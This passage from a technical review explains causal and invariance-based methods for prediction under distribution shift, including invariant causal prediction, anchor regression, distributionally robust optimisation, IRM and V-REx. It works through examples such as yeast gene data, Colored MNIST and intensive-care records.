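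More recent work changes the search method. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, consider targets that depend on several yes-or-no rules all being true. They add rules one at a time, testing for invariance at each step, which avoids the exponential search. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) treats the choice of subset as an optimisation problem with integer variables.

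### The yeast experiment

The main test on real data used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. Peters and colleagues had 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene. They treated the normal samples as one environment and pooled the strains into another. For each target gene, they selected ten candidate causes and ran ICP on subsets of up to three.

They checked each predicted causal gene in the strain that lacked it, which they had held out of the analysis. They counted the prediction as correct if the target's activity in that strain was in the lowest or highest 1% of its distribution in normal yeast.

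ICP produced eight cause-effect pairs that could be checked this way, and six were correct. Random guesses are correct 9.2% of the time, so if the pairs were independent, guessing would get six or more right only about once in 70,000 attempts. Among the eight strongest pairs from each of the other methods, only one or two were correct, which is no better than guessing. The result depended somewhat on the settings. With a looser requirement on model fit, ICP produced 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

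A later analysis ranked the predictions by how stable they were when the data were resampled. According to Bühlmann, the top five were all correct, as were seven of the top nine. These are strong results for a hard problem, but eight pairs is very few for a network of 6,170 genes. The check also counts indirect effects as correct, so it supports the claim that ICP finds causes, but not that those causes are direct.

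### Hidden confounding

A hidden confounder between Y and one of its parents can make the true set of parents fail the test. Suppose that average X₁ differs between environments, that H is hidden, and that

X₂ := X₁ + H
Y := X₂ + H + N,

where X₁, H and N are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and H and N have mean 0. The only observed parent of Y is X₂. But if X₁ has mean m, the best estimate of H from X₂ is (X₂ − m)/2, so the prediction of Y from X₂ changes with m and ICP rejects {X₂}. It keeps {X₁}, because Y = X₁ + 2H + N in every environment, and it keeps {X₁, X₂}, because together the two features reveal H. The output is {X₁}, which is a cause of Y but not a direct one.

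Peters and colleagues proved that, under faithfulness, the output contains only direct or indirect causes of Y with probability at least 1 − α, even if there are hidden confounders. If the environments act on Y directly, no set is invariant, and with enough data the output is empty.

The guarantees for prediction are weaker. In the example, {X₁, X₂} gives the rule 2·X₂ − X₁, which is invariant across all the environments seen so far. It would fail in an environment that changed X₂ directly, because X₂ − X₁ would no longer equal H.

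Peters and colleagues also proposed a weaker test for linear models with hidden confounders. It checks whether some choice of coefficients gives errors with the same distribution in every environment, without requiring the errors to be independent of the features. This restores the original guarantee if the environments affect neither Y nor the confounders directly. However, ordinary regression can't find the coefficients, and the computation needed for a brute-force search grows exponentially with the number of features. A later method, the causal Dantzig, computes them with a simple formula but assumes that environments only add shifts to the variables. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) proposes another approach and gives examples in which it recovers the parents despite some kinds of hidden variable.

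### Nonlinear models and time series

If the true relationship is nonlinear, a linear test usually rejects every set, so the output is empty. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) instead tests whether Y is independent of the environment given the features in the set, which is the same condition without the assumption of linearity. However, the error rate of such tests is hard to guarantee in general.

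In Patel's simulations, tests that should have rejected the true parents 5% of the time rejected them 49% of the time in one design and every time in another. The design that Patel adopted had error rates of 6% to 9%. Large shifts make invariance informative, but they also make it harder to test because they move the environments into different regions of the feature space. A test that adjusts only roughly for the features then picks up this difference even if the mechanism of Y is the same.

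The guarantee does not hold when the test rejects the true parents. In a simulation with 1,000 features, four of them parents, a nonlinear version of ICP selected an average of 0.38 false parents per run at a sample size of 1,000 and none at 2,000. Linear ICP also selected no false parents at the larger size, but it found only half of the true ones. The lasso found all four true parents and six false ones. These averages come from only eight runs.

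*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) extends the method to data collected over time, without requiring known environments. The extended method searches for sets of features such that the distribution of Y given those features stays the same throughout the series. Blocks of consecutive observations can serve as environments because Y does not affect when an observation is made.

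### The stable blanket

ICP is designed to find causes, so the features it outputs may not be the best ones for prediction. In the two-feature example, when only exposure shifts, ICP outputs {X₁}, although {X₁, X₂} is also invariant and halves the error.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the stable blanket to make use of such features. It consists of the parents of Y, the stable direct effects of Y and the other parents of those effects. If the environments change nothing, all the direct effects of Y are stable. If they act on every variable except Y, no direct effect is stable, and the stable blanket contains only the parents of Y.

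Pfister and colleagues proved that no invariant set has a lower mean squared error, averaged over the environments, than the stable blanket. The stable blanket need not be the largest invariant set, because adding an irrelevant feature can leave a set invariant without improving the prediction.

In practice the graph is usually unknown. Stabilised regression scores each subset of predictors for invariance and for accuracy, then averages the regressions that do well on both. It was applied to the levels of proteins from 3,939 genes in mice on two diets, to find genes related to one that helps make cholesterol. Many of the genes it selected were already known to belong to the same pathway or a neighbouring one. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test prediction in a new environment.

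Their analysis also shows when ordinary training comes close to an invariant predictor without any test. In the two-feature example, suppose the instrument's offset varies between training hospitals with mean 0 and variance v. Ordinary regression on the pooled data then gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + v) and X₁ the rest, so the weight on X₂ is 0.5 when v = 0 and 0.1 when v = 8. With v = 8, the expected squared error at a new hospital with offset s is 0.82 + 0.01·s². This is below the causal predictor's error of 1 unless the offset exceeds about 4.2 in magnitude, which is 1.5 times the standard deviation of the training offsets. An explicit search for invariance therefore helps most when new shifts are much larger than those in the training data.

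### When the target's mechanism changes

All these methods need a set of features given which the distribution of Y stays the same. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) drops this requirement when Y is a class label. It allows the mechanism of Y to change and relies instead on an effect of Y whose mechanism stays the same.

For example, suppose that among people with a given exposure, a laboratory reading averages 10 in the sick and 2 in the healthy at every hospital. At a new hospital nobody knows who is sick, but readings at that exposure average 4. The share p of people with that exposure who are sick must then satisfy 10p + 2(1 − p) = 4, so p = 0.25. Repeating this at every level of exposure gives the new distribution of Y given X₁ without labels from the new hospital.

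With L classes, the method needs L − 1 such effects, and their averages must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution. The features used for prediction must include the other parents of these effects and exclude all effects of Y. The classifier therefore uses the average reading at each exposure but does not use the patient's own reading, which could be very informative.

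Since the right features are usually unknown, Goddard and Xiang search for a combination with a low estimated error in the new environment and stable averages across the training environments. The search again grows exponentially with the number of features. In simulations with two classes and one stable effect, their classifier was right about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for stabilised regression and 45% for an ordinary neural network. But they drew the coefficients linking the features to the label from positive values in training and negative values in the test, a change that no method could predict from the training data alone.

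They also used measurements from a light tunnel, a tabletop optical device, to predict whether a lamp's green component was at a low, medium or high level. The neural-network version of their method had the highest accuracy whichever environment they held out. The competing methods did not use the unlabelled data from the held-out environment, so part of the advantage may come from the extra data. The environments differed only in how often each brightness occurred, which is label shift, and they did not compare their method with a standard correction for label shift.

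## Regression that is robust to bounded shifts

Invariant causal prediction either keeps a feature or drops it. In the two-feature example, dropping the laboratory reading X₂ doubles the error at the training hospital, which is a large loss of accuracy to accept if instruments elsewhere are only slightly off. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping such a feature but reducing its weight by an amount that depends on how large a shift the user wants to guard against.

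The method needs an anchor, an observed variable A that influences the system but that nothing in the system influences. The anchor is often an environment label, such as the hospital or the date, but it can also be continuous. It may act on the features X, the target Y or hidden variables H, and the user needs its value only during training.

### The objective and the theorem

Take a linear predictor with coefficients b, and let R = Y − Xᵀb be its residual, with all variables centred at zero. Let P_A R be the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

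E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ · E[(P_A R)²].

If the anchor is an environment label, P_A R is the mean residual in each environment. The first term is then the average variance of the residuals within environments, and the second is γ times the average squared mean residual. A predictor that is usually too high in one hospital and too low in another has a large second term.

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. With γ = 0, only the variation within environments counts, which is equivalent to removing from X and Y everything the anchor predicts and then running the regression. As γ → ∞, the method looks for a set of coefficients that makes the mean residual zero in every environment and, if several sets do, takes the one with the lowest error.

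To compute the estimate, one multiplies the part of each variable that the anchor explains by √γ and then runs ordinary regression. This exaggerates the differences between environments. Since the 1950s, econometricians have used equivalent formulas, called k-class estimators, to estimate causal effects. Rothenhäusler and colleagues added a guarantee about prediction.

Suppose that the data come from a linear SCM in which the anchor adds a shift MA to the variables X, Y and H, where M is a fixed matrix. A new environment replaces MA with some other shift v and leaves everything else alone. Then for every b, the objective above equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v that satisfy

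vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. These shifts fill an ellipsoid. Its shape comes from the training shifts, and its width in every direction grows with √γ.

The proof uses the linearity of the system, which makes the residual in a new environment a noise term plus wᵀv, where the vector w depends only on b and the SCM. The noise contributes E[(R − P_A R)²] to the error and the shift contributes (wᵀv)². The largest value of (wᵀv)² within the ellipsoid is γ · wᵀM E[AAᵀ] Mᵀw, which equals γ · E[(P_A R)²].

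### The two-feature example again

Suppose the instrument's offset s is +1 in one half of the training data and −1 in the other. The mean residual of a·X₁ + b·X₂ is then −b·s, and the objective is

(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b² + γ·b².

The minimum is at b = 1/(2 + γ) and a = 1 − b. At a new hospital with offset s, the expected squared error is 1 − 2b + (2 + s²)·b².

| Offset s | γ = 0 | γ = 1 (ordinary regression) | γ = 4 | Causal predictor |
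|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

At s² = 4, ordinary regression and the causal predictor both have an error of 1.00, and anchor regression with γ = 4 has an error of 0.83. No other linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over offsets between −2 and 2. Anchor regression also has a lower error than the causal predictor beyond the range it was tuned for, up to s² = 2 + 2γ, which is 10 when γ = 4.

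The protection covers only the kind of shift that occurred in training. If the mechanism of Y changes, the predictors that rely more on X₂ still have lower error. For example, if every patient's severity rises by 2, the error is 2.33 for ordinary regression, 3.50 for γ = 4 and 5.00 for the causal predictor.

### When the limit is causal

In this example, the weight on X₂ falls to zero as γ → ∞, which leaves the causal predictor. In general, the limit is causal if the anchor is a valid instrument and moves the features in at least as many independent directions as there are features. A valid instrument influences the features but has no direct effect on Y or on hidden confounders. Under these conditions, the limit is two-stage least squares, a standard method for estimating causal effects despite hidden confounding.

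Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal probability and a hidden confounder H:

X := A + H + N_X
Y := X + 2H + N_Y

H and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67 because H raises both X and Y. Since the anchor moves the average of X and the average of Y by the same amount, anchor regression recovers the causal coefficient as γ → ∞. But other coefficients can predict better in some environments. In a new environment that shifts X by 1.8, the expected squared error is 5.00 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for ordinary regression and 4.29 for anchor regression with γ = 5.

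If the anchor instead acts on the confounder, so that H := A + N_H and X := H + N_X, then raising A by 1 raises the average of X by 1 and the average of Y by 3, so the limit is 3. The data no longer identify the causal coefficient, which is still 1. But 3 is the safer coefficient if future environments also shift H, because its error is 5 for a shift of any size t, while the causal coefficient's error is 5 + 4t².

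The limit may also fail to be causal if there are too few kinds of shift. In the hospital example, if a hidden confounder affected both exposure and severity, changes in the instrument would still push the weight on X₂ to zero, but the weight on X₁ would remain confounded.

Bühlmann calls the penalty "causal regularization" because, under the instrument assumptions, it pulls ordinary regression towards the causal coefficients. When those coefficients are not identifiable, he describes the result as a "diluted" form of causality. Ridge regression instead pulls all the coefficients towards zero. It also has a worst-case interpretation, as protection against independent measurement errors in the features.

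Comparing the coefficients at γ = 0 with those as γ → ∞ also helps check for confounding. If they are the same, every γ in between gives the same coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that these coefficients are then causal, provided that the graph has no cycles, some anchor acts directly on each feature, the limit removes all mean residuals, and no effects happen to cancel.

### Results on real data

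The first of the original paper's two experiments used the activity of 12,948 genes in 13 human tissues to test whether the genes most strongly associated with a target gene in one tissue would also be among the strongest in another. The anchors were measured characteristics of the samples, such as sex and genetic background. Ranking genes by how far their coefficients stayed from zero as γ varied from 0 to 1 gave more repeatable lists of up to 20 genes than the lasso did. The improvement was in selecting features, and prediction across tissues remained very poor. The lasso explained 37% of the variance on new samples from the same tissue, but on other tissues it did slightly worse than predicting the mean.

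In the second experiment, the researchers predicted 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the date as the anchor. They trained on four fifths of the two-year period and tested on the rest, rotating the test block. They measured the 90th percentile of the daily error to emphasize the bad days. The best γ, about 2, reduced this percentile by 10% compared with ordinary regression. Because they chose γ on the test blocks, the 10% is somewhat optimistic.

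The largest application is in intensive care. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. It also tested a version of anchor regression that replaces the linear predictor with boosted decision trees, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The task was to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead in a database left out of training. The tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% for four databases and 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, while linear anchor regression reduced it by 1% to 3% for three databases.

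Even small gains like these are useful because local data are expensive. For some databases, matching the anchor model would have taken about twice as many local patients as matching the model without the penalty. However, the gains depend on a good choice of γ, and the error varied far more between databases than between methods. The linear theory also assumes equal noise in every database, which was clearly false here.

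### Choosing γ

If future shifts are likely to be about twice as large as those in training, the theorem suggests γ = 4, because γ scales the square of the shift. The size of future shifts is usually unknown. For Gaussian data, γ also corresponds to a percentile, and anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the expected error across values of the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on this correspondence when the data are not Gaussian. They recommend leaving out whole environments or days in turn and choosing the γ that minimises a high percentile of the error on the data left out.

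This works only if future environments differ from the training data about as much as the training environments differ from one another. In the intensive-care study, leaving out one database at a time typically gave a γ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider these values reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three most unusual ones. Minimising the worst error instead of the average does not easily solve this problem, because the database with the worst error may simply have the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

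The best γ also depended on other settings. In the linear models, a tenfold increase in ordinary regularisation lowered the best γ roughly tenfold, so it is risky to set γ from the expected size of the shift alone. The choice of anchor mattered less than the theory suggests. Using diagnosis codes as the anchor improved some predictions, even though hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, which violates the assumption that nothing in the system influences the anchor.

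*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) introduces targeted anchor regression, which uses partial knowledge of future shifts. The user specifies the expected average shift and the directions that need extra protection, so the ellipsoid no longer has to match the shape of the training shifts.

### Shifts in new directions

No choice of γ widens the ellipsoid in directions in which the training environments never differed. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study future shifts in such directions. They consider linear models with hidden confounding, in which environments shift only the features. Several models can then fit the training data equally well but imply different worst-case errors for the same predictor, so the true worst-case error is only partly identified. For each predictor, Kostin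 and colleagues therefore take the largest worst-case error that any of these models implies.

If a feature never shifted in training, hidden confounding could explain any part of its correlation with Y, so its causal effect β could be anything between −C and C, where C is a limit the user must supply. If the feature then shifts by t and the predictor gives it weight b, the error grows by (β − b)²·t², which is (C + |b|)²·t² in the worst case. With C = 1, the worst-case increase is 2.25·t² for a weight of 0.5 and t² for a weight of zero. Some weight can still be worthwhile if the shift is small, because the feature also helps prediction. Kostin and colleagues proved that for large shifts in new directions, the best predictor gives those directions no weight.

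Ordinary regression and anchor regression generally give some weight to new directions of shift, so their worst-case errors grow faster than necessary as the shift gets larger. If the future shift lies entirely in new directions, the two methods' errors grow at the same rate, and anchor regression loses its advantage over ordinary regression.

Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 target genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on normal cells and on cells in which one of those three genes was knocked out, then tested on mixtures of that knockout and the other two. When the test cells had only the knockout seen in training, anchor regression and a related method did best. Once the test data included other knockouts, both did worse than ordinary regression, and the new method had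 the lowest error.

The new criterion is very cautious. In the hospital example, the training data show changes only in the instrument, so they cannot rule out that hidden confounding explains the whole association between exposure and severity. To protect against large enough shifts in exposure alone, the criterion gives exposure no weight, even though it is the true cause. Someone who knows that exposure causes the disease would do better to use that knowledge.

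### Comparison with distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) also minimises a worst-case error, but usually over all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. The distance may measure, for instance, how much one would have to reweight or move the training examples. DRO therefore needs neither a causal model nor an anchor, and it covers small changes of every kind, including changes in the mechanism of Y.

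It handles large shifts of a particular kind poorly. To cover an instrument offset of 2, the allowed distance must be large enough to include every other distribution equally far away, and guarding against all of these can make the predictions needlessly cautious. Anchor regression can cover the same offset without covering the others, but its guarantee depends on linearity and on training data that contain the right kinds of shift.

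A variant called group DRO minimises the largest error across the training environments, and therefore also the largest error across all mixtures of them. In the two-feature example, offsets of +1 and −1 lead to the same error, so group DRO chooses the same predictor as ordinary regression and gives no extra protection against an offset of 2.

Group DRO can also concentrate on the wrong environments. The mean squared error in an environment is the squared mean residual plus the variance of the residuals, so a hospital with unusually unpredictable patients can have the largest error without any shift. Anchor regression puts its extra penalty only on the mean residuals.

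However, anchor regression averages over the training environments, so rare shifts have little influence on the ellipsoid. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. The average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, so covering the rare shifts takes γ = 10, which is far more than the common shifts need. Londschien's method, which borrows an idea from DRO, replaces the average squared mean residual with its average over the worst environments. Using the worst 10%, it covers the rare shifts with γ = 1.

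Londschien tested the method by predicting New York taxi fares, with 261 pickup zones as environments. The models learned from about six million trips in July 2019 and then predicted fares for about 200,000 trips in April 2020, during the pandemic. At a similar average error, the new method had a lower error than ordinary anchor regression in the worst tenth of the data, ranked by zone. But if the shifts follow an elliptical distribution, focusing on the worst environments gives the same predictor as a larger γ and makes the estimate noisier.

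## Invariance penalties for neural networks

All the methods so far start from features that someone has already measured and named, such as exposure, a laboratory reading or the activity of a gene. Images don't come with such features. No fixed set of pixels corresponds to the shape of a cow, since the cow can stand anywhere in the picture, and the causal relations hold between the things photographed, not between pixels. Text has a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Testing subsets for invariance would be pointless here, even if a computer could test every subset of several hundred thousand pixels.

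In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed learning the features instead. A network Φ turns the input into a representation, and a classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. The aim is a representation for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Suppose that 80% of cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. The best way to use grass as evidence differs between the countries, but the best way to use the animal's shape doesn't, so the representation should keep the shape and discard the grass.

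### From IRM to IRMv1

Written out, IRM has two levels:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower R_e(w′∘Φ).

R_e is the risk in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. Without the constraint, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. For the usual loss functions, the best classifier depends only on the average of Y given the representation, so the constraint requires this average to be the same in every environment. This is weaker than the condition in invariant causal prediction, because the noise around the average may differ between environments. A representation that discards everything can also satisfy the constraint, but it predicts badly, which makes the sum of risks larger.

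The difficulty is computational. To check a single candidate Φ, one would have to train the best classifier for it in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Here Φ outputs the prediction and w is a number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM, and a larger λ puts more weight on invariance.

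Penalizing the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment is more obvious, but it fails because a classifier can undo what the representation does. If Φ shrinks a spurious feature to a thousandth of its size, the best classifier multiplies it by a thousand, so the penalty stays large until the feature disappears, when the penalty drops suddenly. A penalty based on the derivative of the risk with respect to w changes smoothly instead. Fixing w at 1 loses no generality for linear classifiers, since Φ can absorb any other value.

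But IRMv1 is weaker than the full constraint because it compares w only with rescaled versions of itself, not with every possible function of the representation. This gives one equation per environment. In the two-feature example, suppose the laboratory instrument's offset is +1 in one hospital and −1 in the other. Ordinary linear regression then predicts severity as (2/3)·X₁ + (1/3)·X₂. Rescaling this prediction would not improve it in either hospital, so its penalty is exactly zero, and IRMv1 chooses it among linear predictors whatever the value of λ. The full constraint would reject it, because patients with the same prediction are sicker on average by 0.73 in the hospital with the negative offset.

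### Colored MNIST

The standard test for these methods is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0–4 as class 0 and 5–9 as class 1, then flipped each label with probability 25%. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, then swapped the colour with probability 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

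Because of the label noise, shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour predicts it with 90% and 80% accuracy in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. The noise is essential to the design because without it, shape would be the better feature in training too.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
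| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

ERM learned to use the colour. Its training accuracy was slightly above the 85% that colour gives on average, so it must also have memorised some of the noise. IRMv1's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in the test, within about 8 points of the ceiling.

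However, the comparison favours IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by their accuracy in the test environment, and that ERM was not tuned in the same way. They repeated the experiment with a squared loss and random settings. IRMv1 still usually had a much lower test error than ERM, but choosing the settings with the best training objective would have given a model that did worse than always predicting zero.

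### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, invariance across enough training environments extends to all environments. With d input dimensions and a representation of rank r, this requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, or 100 when d = 100 and r = 10. They did not prove an equivalent theorem for nonlinear models, but hoped that two environments would often be enough, as they were in Colored MNIST.

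In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found exactly how many training environments IRM needs in a simple classification model. The label is +1 or −1, and the input is a mixture of hidden features. Some of these features have the same Gaussian distribution given the label in every environment. The others, called spurious features, have a mean and variance that depend on the environment. If the mixture is linear and there is unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions, except in degenerate cases.

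For example, suppose there are two spurious features, each equal to a multiple of the label plus independent noise of variance 1. The multiples are 1 and 0.5 in the first training environment, and 0.5 and 1 in the second. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum is 1.5 times the label plus noise of variance 2 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum is right 86% of the time in both, and IRM cannot rule it out. In a new environment where both multiples are −1, the same classifier is right only 8% of the time. A third training environment in which the multiples did not add up to 1.5 would have shown that the sum is not invariant.

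With more spurious features, more combinations of them satisfy the invariance constraint, and each new environment removes only one degree of freedom. Below the threshold number of environments, the IRM solution always uses spurious features, because they lower the training error without violating the constraint. A predictor that uses only spurious features can even have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Photographs can differ in lighting, background, camera and season, among other things, while most data sets have only a handful of environments.

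### The nonlinear case

For nonlinear mixtures the result is worse, and adding environments does not help in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments. Everywhere else, it uses all the features, exactly as ERM would. Almost all the training data fall where it uses only the invariant features, so its invariance penalty is tiny, and the penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows. No realistic amount of data would distinguish this predictor from the one IRM is meant to find.

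A new environment only moderately different from the training environments lies almost entirely in the second region. There the predictor makes the same mistakes as ERM, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on nearly every input. Preventing this requires training environments that nearly cover the range of possible test environments, but in that case ERM would do well too.

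This proves that the IRM objective cannot exclude such a predictor. Training a real network may still not produce one, since networks tend to learn some functions much more readily than others. So if IRM works on images, the network or the training procedure must be part of the reason.

### When the penalty makes things worse

Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can fail where full IRM succeeds, even in a problem with only two binary features. They reduced Colored MNIST to a shape and a colour, each +1 or −1. With the original noise levels, a strong penalty leads to the intended predictor. IRMv1 fails in their second setting, where shape predicts the label better than colour does. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training environments, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other.

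Take predictors whose sign follows the shape, with size p if the colour agrees with the shape and q if it doesn't. If the colour disagrees with the label with probability β, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)·p² + (0.1 + 0.8β)·q² = (0.9 − β)·p + (β − 0.1)·q.

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies this equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. There are four solutions. One is to predict zero always, and one is the invariant predictor, p = q = 0.8. The other two, p = 0.96 with q = 0.29 and the reverse, depend on the colour. With a strong penalty, IRMv1 chooses the solution with the lowest training loss:

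| Predictor | p | q | Training losses | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, strong penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and the reliance grows with λ. Adding environments doesn't change this unless colour disagrees with the label in more than about 28% of cases on average. The harm here is only to confidence, because the first three predictors all follow the shape and so are right 90% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these noise levels, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, though IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

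They also found that requiring exact invariance does not work when there is sampling error. In one example with three environments, they changed the noise levels by at most half a percentage point, as might happen by chance in a finite data set. The only predictor that then met the linear condition exactly was the one that always predicts zero. A moderate λ allows for such errors, but the right value depends on the amount of data, and there was no principled way to choose it.

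### Making the errors equal

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their method, V-REx, minimises

Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m),

where β now stands for the weight of the penalty, and the variance is taken over the m training environments. In Colored MNIST, a predictor based on colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, while one based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large β favours shape because its errors are equal.

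Group DRO minimises the largest training error, so it would choose colour here, because colour's largest error is 20% and shape's is 25%. Krueger and colleagues instead extrapolate the trend in error between environments. If colour's error rises from 10% to 20%, another step of the same size takes it to 30%, which is higher than shape's 25%. If a feature's error is the same in every environment, extrapolation leaves it unchanged.

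Krueger et al. (2021) proved that in a linear SCM, a predictor with equal errors across the training environments must use the causal coefficients if those environments include three different interventions on each feature. The features must include all the causal parents of Y, no environment may change the mechanism of Y, and the noise in Y must have the same variance for all inputs. Two interventions are not enough because the squared error is quadratic in the size of the shift, so it can be equal at two different shifts. This happens with the instrument offsets of +1 and −1, for which V-REx and IRMv1 both choose the same predictor as ordinary regression.

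V-REx has trouble when some environments are noisier than others. If one hospital's patients' outcomes are inherently harder to predict, V-REx can equalise the errors only by predicting worse in the other hospitals. IRM doesn't have this problem, and it did better than V-REx in simulations with unequal noise.

With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRMv1, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on Colored MNIST and IRMv1 reached 66.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. V-REx clearly outperformed IRMv1 when the environments also differed in how often each class, digit or shade appeared. But in the hardest of these variants, only 2% to 24% of randomly chosen settings made V-REx better than guessing, and none did for IRMv1. In a stricter comparison on Colored MNIST, which selected settings without test data, V-REx averaged 52.1%, ERM 52.0% and IRM 51.8%.

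*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance in the penalty with its square root, to give the penalty a better theoretical basis and a rule for setting its weight. The earlier objections apply to both versions, since Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to this whole family of methods.

### When IRM has an advantage

Despite these failures, IRM may still have an advantage over ERM under some kinds of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data the two methods need under different shifts. Under covariate shift, the best prediction from all the features is already invariant, so both methods approach the same predictor with similar amounts of data, and the penalty brings no benefit.

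If a hidden confounder or an effect of the target creates the spurious correlation, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. IRM gets within a distance √ε of the right coefficients with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance takes 16 times as many. This guarantee covers linear and polynomial models. It does not contradict the results of Rosenfeld and colleagues because it assumes that the environments are numerous and varied enough. The number of environments must grow like n^p for n input dimensions and polynomials of degree p, so a quadratic relationship in 100 dimensions requires on the order of 10,000.

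Experiments on variants of Colored MNIST fitted the theory. When the correlation between colour and label came only from how the images were selected, neither method was consistently better. When it came from a confounder, IRM was wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing, and ERM was wrong 70% of the time.

A different problem arises when the input completely determines the label. When people label clear photographs of cows and camels, for example, the animal's shape determines the label and the background adds no information. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) showed that both ERM and IRM can fail on such data, although Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that ERM has a good chance of succeeding.

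For example, let shape and background each be 0 or 1, and let the label equal the shape. A classifier that gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0.5, with a threshold of 0.75, makes no mistakes in training. It satisfies the IRM constraint because no classifier can do better in any training environment, and infinitely many other classifiers satisfy it too. If a new environment contains a background with the value −2, the classifier gives a cow with shape 1 a score of 0 and misclassifies it.

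"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" adds to IRM a preference for representations that carry less information, an idea known as the information bottleneck. In practice, the method, IB-IRM, adds γ·Var(Φ), the variance of the network's output, to the IRMv1 objective. Ignoring an image's background, for example, reduces this variance without adding errors. The paper proves that the ideal version of IB-IRM succeeds in linear problems both when the invariant features determine the label up to pure noise and when spurious features contain additional information about the label. In the first case, the invariant features in new environments must stay within the range seen in training. The paper also proves that without this condition, no algorithm can guarantee success if the training data leave a gap between the classes.

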